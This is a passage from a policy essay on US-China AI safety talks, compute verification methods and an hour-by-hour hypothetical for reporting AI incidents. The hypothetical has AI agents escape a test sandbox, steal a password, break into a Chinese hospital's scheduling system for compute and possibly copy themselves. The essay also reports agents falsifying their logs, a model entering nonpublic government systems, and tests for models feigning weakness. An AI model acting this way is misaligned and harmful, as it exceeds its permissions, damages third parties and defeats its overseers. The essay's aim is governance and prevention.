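Washington could meet the first principle fairly easily by answering every question it asks Beijing. It has already done badly on the second. Cai mentioned cloud services in May, and in November the Commerce Department restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. The third is hard to meet in any two-country channel because others can't listen in, but the two governments could publish what they learned from an incident once it was over.

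Xiao also wants a calm period before each meeting, and protection for researchers and their employers from political, regulatory or reputational consequences. That protection would help Americans too. A Chinese engineer who fears trouble at home or at an American airport will probably stay away or recite the official position, and the American side would learn little either way.

The usual American condition is that China should send people who understand the technology. Seth Center, who led the State Department's team in Geneva in 2024, said in an interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), that his Chinese counterparts were courteous but sought geopolitical advantage. China's delegation did include technical agencies. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists its science ministry,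 its industry ministry and its internet regulator, the CAC, as well as diplomats. The American officials came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. The statement names agencies, not people, so the Chinese ministries may have sent generalists. But it suggests that asking for "technical agencies" would not be enough. Each side should ask for people who have tested a frontier model.

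MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to pair its experts with officials senior enough to act. Rumors in July suggested that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the most powerful men in the party. MacCarthy and Schonander thought his presence would make the meeting somewhat political, and that Washington should send someone of equal rank but still bring its experts.

Americans also want to know what China requires of its own developers. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that success would mean each side seeing enough of what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, that suspicion is no longer an excuse for recklessness. China offers some evidence of its safety work, but much is missing. According to Concordia AI figures cited in the article, Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier safety rose by about 60% between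 June 2025 and April 2026. Yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year. TC260's framework asks developers to validate safety during training, but it is only guidance, as Poe Zhao told The Indian Express.

Beijing could ask equally uncomfortable questions, such as which American official can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The government's own testers do not have that power. Each side would more easily believe the other's promises if it could name the law behind them.

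The last American worry is delay. Kimmel reports that one hawkish camp expects Beijing to draw talks out to put off changes it dislikes. He adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as wanting one friendly item in an otherwise quarrelsome summit document. Deadlines and specific outputs would make stalling easier to spot. For instance, the two sides could promise to exchange written definitions of a serious incident by their second meeting, and to announce whether each meeting took place. They have not announced whether the round due in November took place.

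Some American motives for talking would give China good reason to hold back. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials said that talks offer Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Center advised American negotiators to have a formula to "test, press and verify" Chinese commitments, and to remember that the United States "must lead in all facets of AI". A Chinese official who heard both pieces of advice would wonder whether the checks were meant to protect the agreement or America's lead in AI.

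### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan wants each country to reduce AI risks for its own sake. He thinks trust between the two governments is unnecessary, and unrealistic at present. He hopes each side can become more confident that the other understands AI, its risks and how to reduce them, but he doesn't expect either to become confident of the other's intentions.

If Chinese officials say that they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can't take their word for it. But Sheehan writes that a dialogue often makes clear whether the other side has put serious thought and effort into a problem. For example, if the Chinese delegation said that it tests whether models hide their abilities, an American could ask how the testers tell a weak model from one that is pretending to be weak, and what result would make them delay a release. Somebody who had done the work could answer in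 detail, which somebody with only a prepared statement probably couldn't do.

A government that understands how it might lose control of a model should expect a lower payoff from racing alone, so evidence that it understands is indirect evidence that it is playing the first game rather than the second. The inference isn't secure, because an official might understand the danger and still decide that being first is worth it.

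Sheehan suggests deciding which techniques to share by weighing how much safety they add against how much capability they add. In his example, a method that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. The figures are illustrative, since nobody can measure these things so precisely.

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is a precedent for working in parallel. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its policy depend on the other's. Each already wanted humans to control the weapons, and the negotiators only had to settle when and how to announce it. But working in parallel can produce only the restraint that each side would choose anyway.

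Sheehan accepts that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on where the technology goes. It would be insufficient if safety came to require a limit that each side wanted to escape. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, argue that safety already requires such a limit. Under their proposed agreement, Washington and Beijing would lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research. Because the parties don't trust each other, the proposal relies heavily on verification. Governments that had spent several years on parallel work would know each other's experts but would not have built any devices for checking a limit. To avoid that, they could pay for research on verification now, without agreeing on any limit.

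### What can governments check now?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four tasks. An inspector has to confirm that:

1. a developer really produced its models in the way it declared;
2. those models have the properties that the rules require, such as a passing result on a test for help with weapons;
3. known data centers are doing nothing besides their declared work;
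4. nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips.

The first two tasks concern declared computing and the last two concern undeclared computing, so a government could do the first two very well and still miss a secret project.

They describe six mostly independent layers of checking for these tasks. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use external devices that intercept data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. These three are the closest to ready. The technical layers could be more exact, but a determined state could probably get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems.

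Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and similarly concludes that physical inspection and rough power monitoring are usable today. On-chip meters that count a chip's calculations, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still need research. One estimate he cites for on-chip mechanisms is 18 months to four years of development, then another four years until enough of the new chips are in use, so a treaty that depended on them would have to wait until the early 2030s. Ansari thinks nobody can make a chip that a state could never break into, so the devices should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace, which is similar to the standard nuclear inspectors use.

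Even the usable methods have gaps. Software can recognize AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but that figure comes from tests with cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to hide their training. Power records alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published figure for how often they would raise a false alarm, and a false accusation between the US and China could do as much damage as a missed violation.

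Hidden data centers are easier to find when they are large. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure size in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. A site with about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd for a building its size. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

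American companies train their best models on more than 100,000 chips, so at present a rival could hardly miss a frontier project that wasn't hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Outsiders have traced about 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of 10,000 is based on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

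Satellites can't reliably find the small clusters that a strict agreement would cover. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten list, the one from Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, about a six-hundredth of the size satellites can reliably find. Such an agreement would have to rely on tracking new chips from the factory, which is feasible while few factories can make them. China would need to admit inspectors to the plants that make Huawei's chips. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power a dangerous model needs, so one could be trained on smaller clusters that are harder to find.

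*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a newer way to check the work done at known data centers. An inspector records fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a data center. A fingerprint is a short code, computed from a large amount of data, that would change if anybody altered the data. The operator may later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The inspector doesn't have to trust the operator's chips, but the method doesn't reveal data centers that the inspector doesn't know about or show whether the declared work is safe.

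| Method | What it could show | Usable now? | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location of large data centers | Yes | Only what is visible from outside |
| Power records | A site's approximate computing | Roughly | When and how heavily the site works |
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips | Yes, with consent | Layout, suppliers, and openings for spies |
| Whistleblowers, interviews | Almost any violation | Yes, with uncertain results | Staff, and any secrets they know |
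| Traffic fingerprints | Whether declared work matches the traffic | No | Details of the work an inspector asks about |
| On-chip meters | Amount of computing | No | Computing totals; more if the meter has a back door |
| Joint or outside testing | What a model can do | Yes for released models | The tests, and the model if it is unreleased |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that more access, such as physical inspections, can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, which they find hopeful. But access is what both governments are least willing to give. Beijing insists that transparency about weapons should be voluntary, and it is hard to imagine Washington letting Chinese engineers walk around a data center that trains a model as sensitive as Mythos. Ansari describes a partial remedy from earlier research, in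 which the two sides run their checks on a small cluster of computers that they both trust, though somebody would still have to bring the evidence to that cluster.

Joint testing of models looks easier because it needs no inspection of buildings, but even companies in the same country find it hard to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that earlier in the year Anthropic and OpenAI only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's models, even though they share a legal system and the models were already public. For Chinese and American laboratories, separate tests of similar abilities may be more realistic. Singer mentions that the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Such agreement shows that Chinese testers are competent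 without either side having to open its laboratory, but it doesn't show that anyone would act on a bad result.

The two governments could check a few modest promises today. Americans can test a Chinese open-weight model after its release to see whether the developer kept dangerous abilities out. Both governments can watch for very large new data centers. Neither could confidently verify a limit on training, so a government that signed one now would rely mostly on its spies to check compliance.

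### An AI incident, hour by hour

A promise to report accidents is easier to check than most, because the victim often discovers the accident anyway. If Washington hid an intrusion into a Chinese network and Chinese engineers found it a week later, Beijing would know the promise was worthless. The chance of detecting a broken promise, q in the game, is therefore fairly high even without inspectors.

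According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a US ally, but the hypothetical case below involves China. The deadlines in that case are only examples.

On a Saturday morning, an American company is testing a group of AI agents in California. They escape from the test environment, steal a password and enter the scheduling system of a hospital in Guangzhou, where they look for spare computing power. Appointments begin to disappear. Five hours later, an engineer at the company notices the traffic.

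If American law gave the company six hours to tell its own government, officials would then have to decide whether the incident met the threshold for telling the other government. Experts who have discussed the threshold disagree about whether unauthorized access is enough or whether there has to be serious harm. The two governments could use both tests, reporting any intrusion into an agreed list of protected systems, such as hospitals, banks and power grids, and other intrusions only if they caused serious harm. Because the hospital is on the list, officials in Washington would not have to debate how much harm a lost appointment does.

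The American duty officer contacts the Chinese one. Neither government has named an office, but the American officer could work at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the Chinese officer at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has authority over Chinese developers. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The comparison is slightly misleading, because the people who most need to talk in the first hours are engineers, and the presidents can't help them with tasks such as closing a network port. The presidents should still be told quickly if the agents reach something like a nuclear command system.

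The message follows a form that both sides agreed on beforehand. It gives:

- the time the intrusion began and the Chinese systems that the agents are known to have reached;
- the internet addresses and stolen password that they used, so that the hospital can lock them out;
- the exact time at which the company will shut the agents down;
- a statement that no government agency directed them;
- the name of an engineer who can answer questions.

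The message leaves out the model's parameters, its design and any detail of the escape that the hospital doesn't need. Paul Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, and the Americans could not make sure that China used the message only for defense.

Chinese officials may suspect that the message is a cover story for an American spying operation that went wrong. The statement about government agencies won't reassure them much, since a spy would say the same. The addresses and the shutdown time are better evidence. If the traffic stops at the promised minute, the Americans evidently control its source. By handing over the password, they have also given up a way in that a spy would want to keep. This makes an ongoing attack less likely, though it doesn't prove that the intrusion was an accident. Chinese officials are most likely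 to retaliate if they believe an attack is still under way.

The Chinese officer acknowledges the message within an hour, without accepting any explanation or assigning blame. A second reply within twelve hours covers whether the traffic stopped, what damage the hospital found, and whether the agents left copies of themselves on other machines. Until then, neither government makes public accusations or retaliates.

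Beijing might not send that second reply. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer thinks that a major security incident could lead China to close itself off instead of sharing what happened, as it did with COVID-19. She was discussing how an incident might change China's policy on open models, but the same secrecy would be a problem here. If the agents had copied themselves to a server in Shenzhen, the American engineers could not find the copies without Chinese help.

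Over the next month, the company writes an account of the failure, and engineers from both countries meet to review it. They can't rely on the agents' logs, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified theirs. The company should preserve records from equipment the agents couldn't reach, and give the Chinese desk a fingerprint of those records on the first day so that nobody can edit them later without being noticed. If the American notice was late, Washington explains why in writing at the next round of the dialogue. This penalty is mild, but Chinese negotiators reportedly want to settle what happens when a government fails to report, and a harsher penalty would be less likely to survive.

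The reverse case is harder. Suppose agents running on a downloaded Chinese model attack a bank in Ohio. The developer in China may know nothing about it and can't switch the agents off. Washington would have to write first to ask whether Beijing recognizes the attack, and an honest "we don't know" would sound evasive. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In the first hours, both governments may be unsure which kind they are facing, so the channel needs a form for questions as well as warnings.

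Both sides should practice all of this before a real emergency. Xiao has suggested joint or parallel exercises based on imagined AI incidents. The two desks could start smaller, by sending a test message every month at an unannounced hour. If a message went unanswered, both governments would learn before an emergency that the line didn't work.
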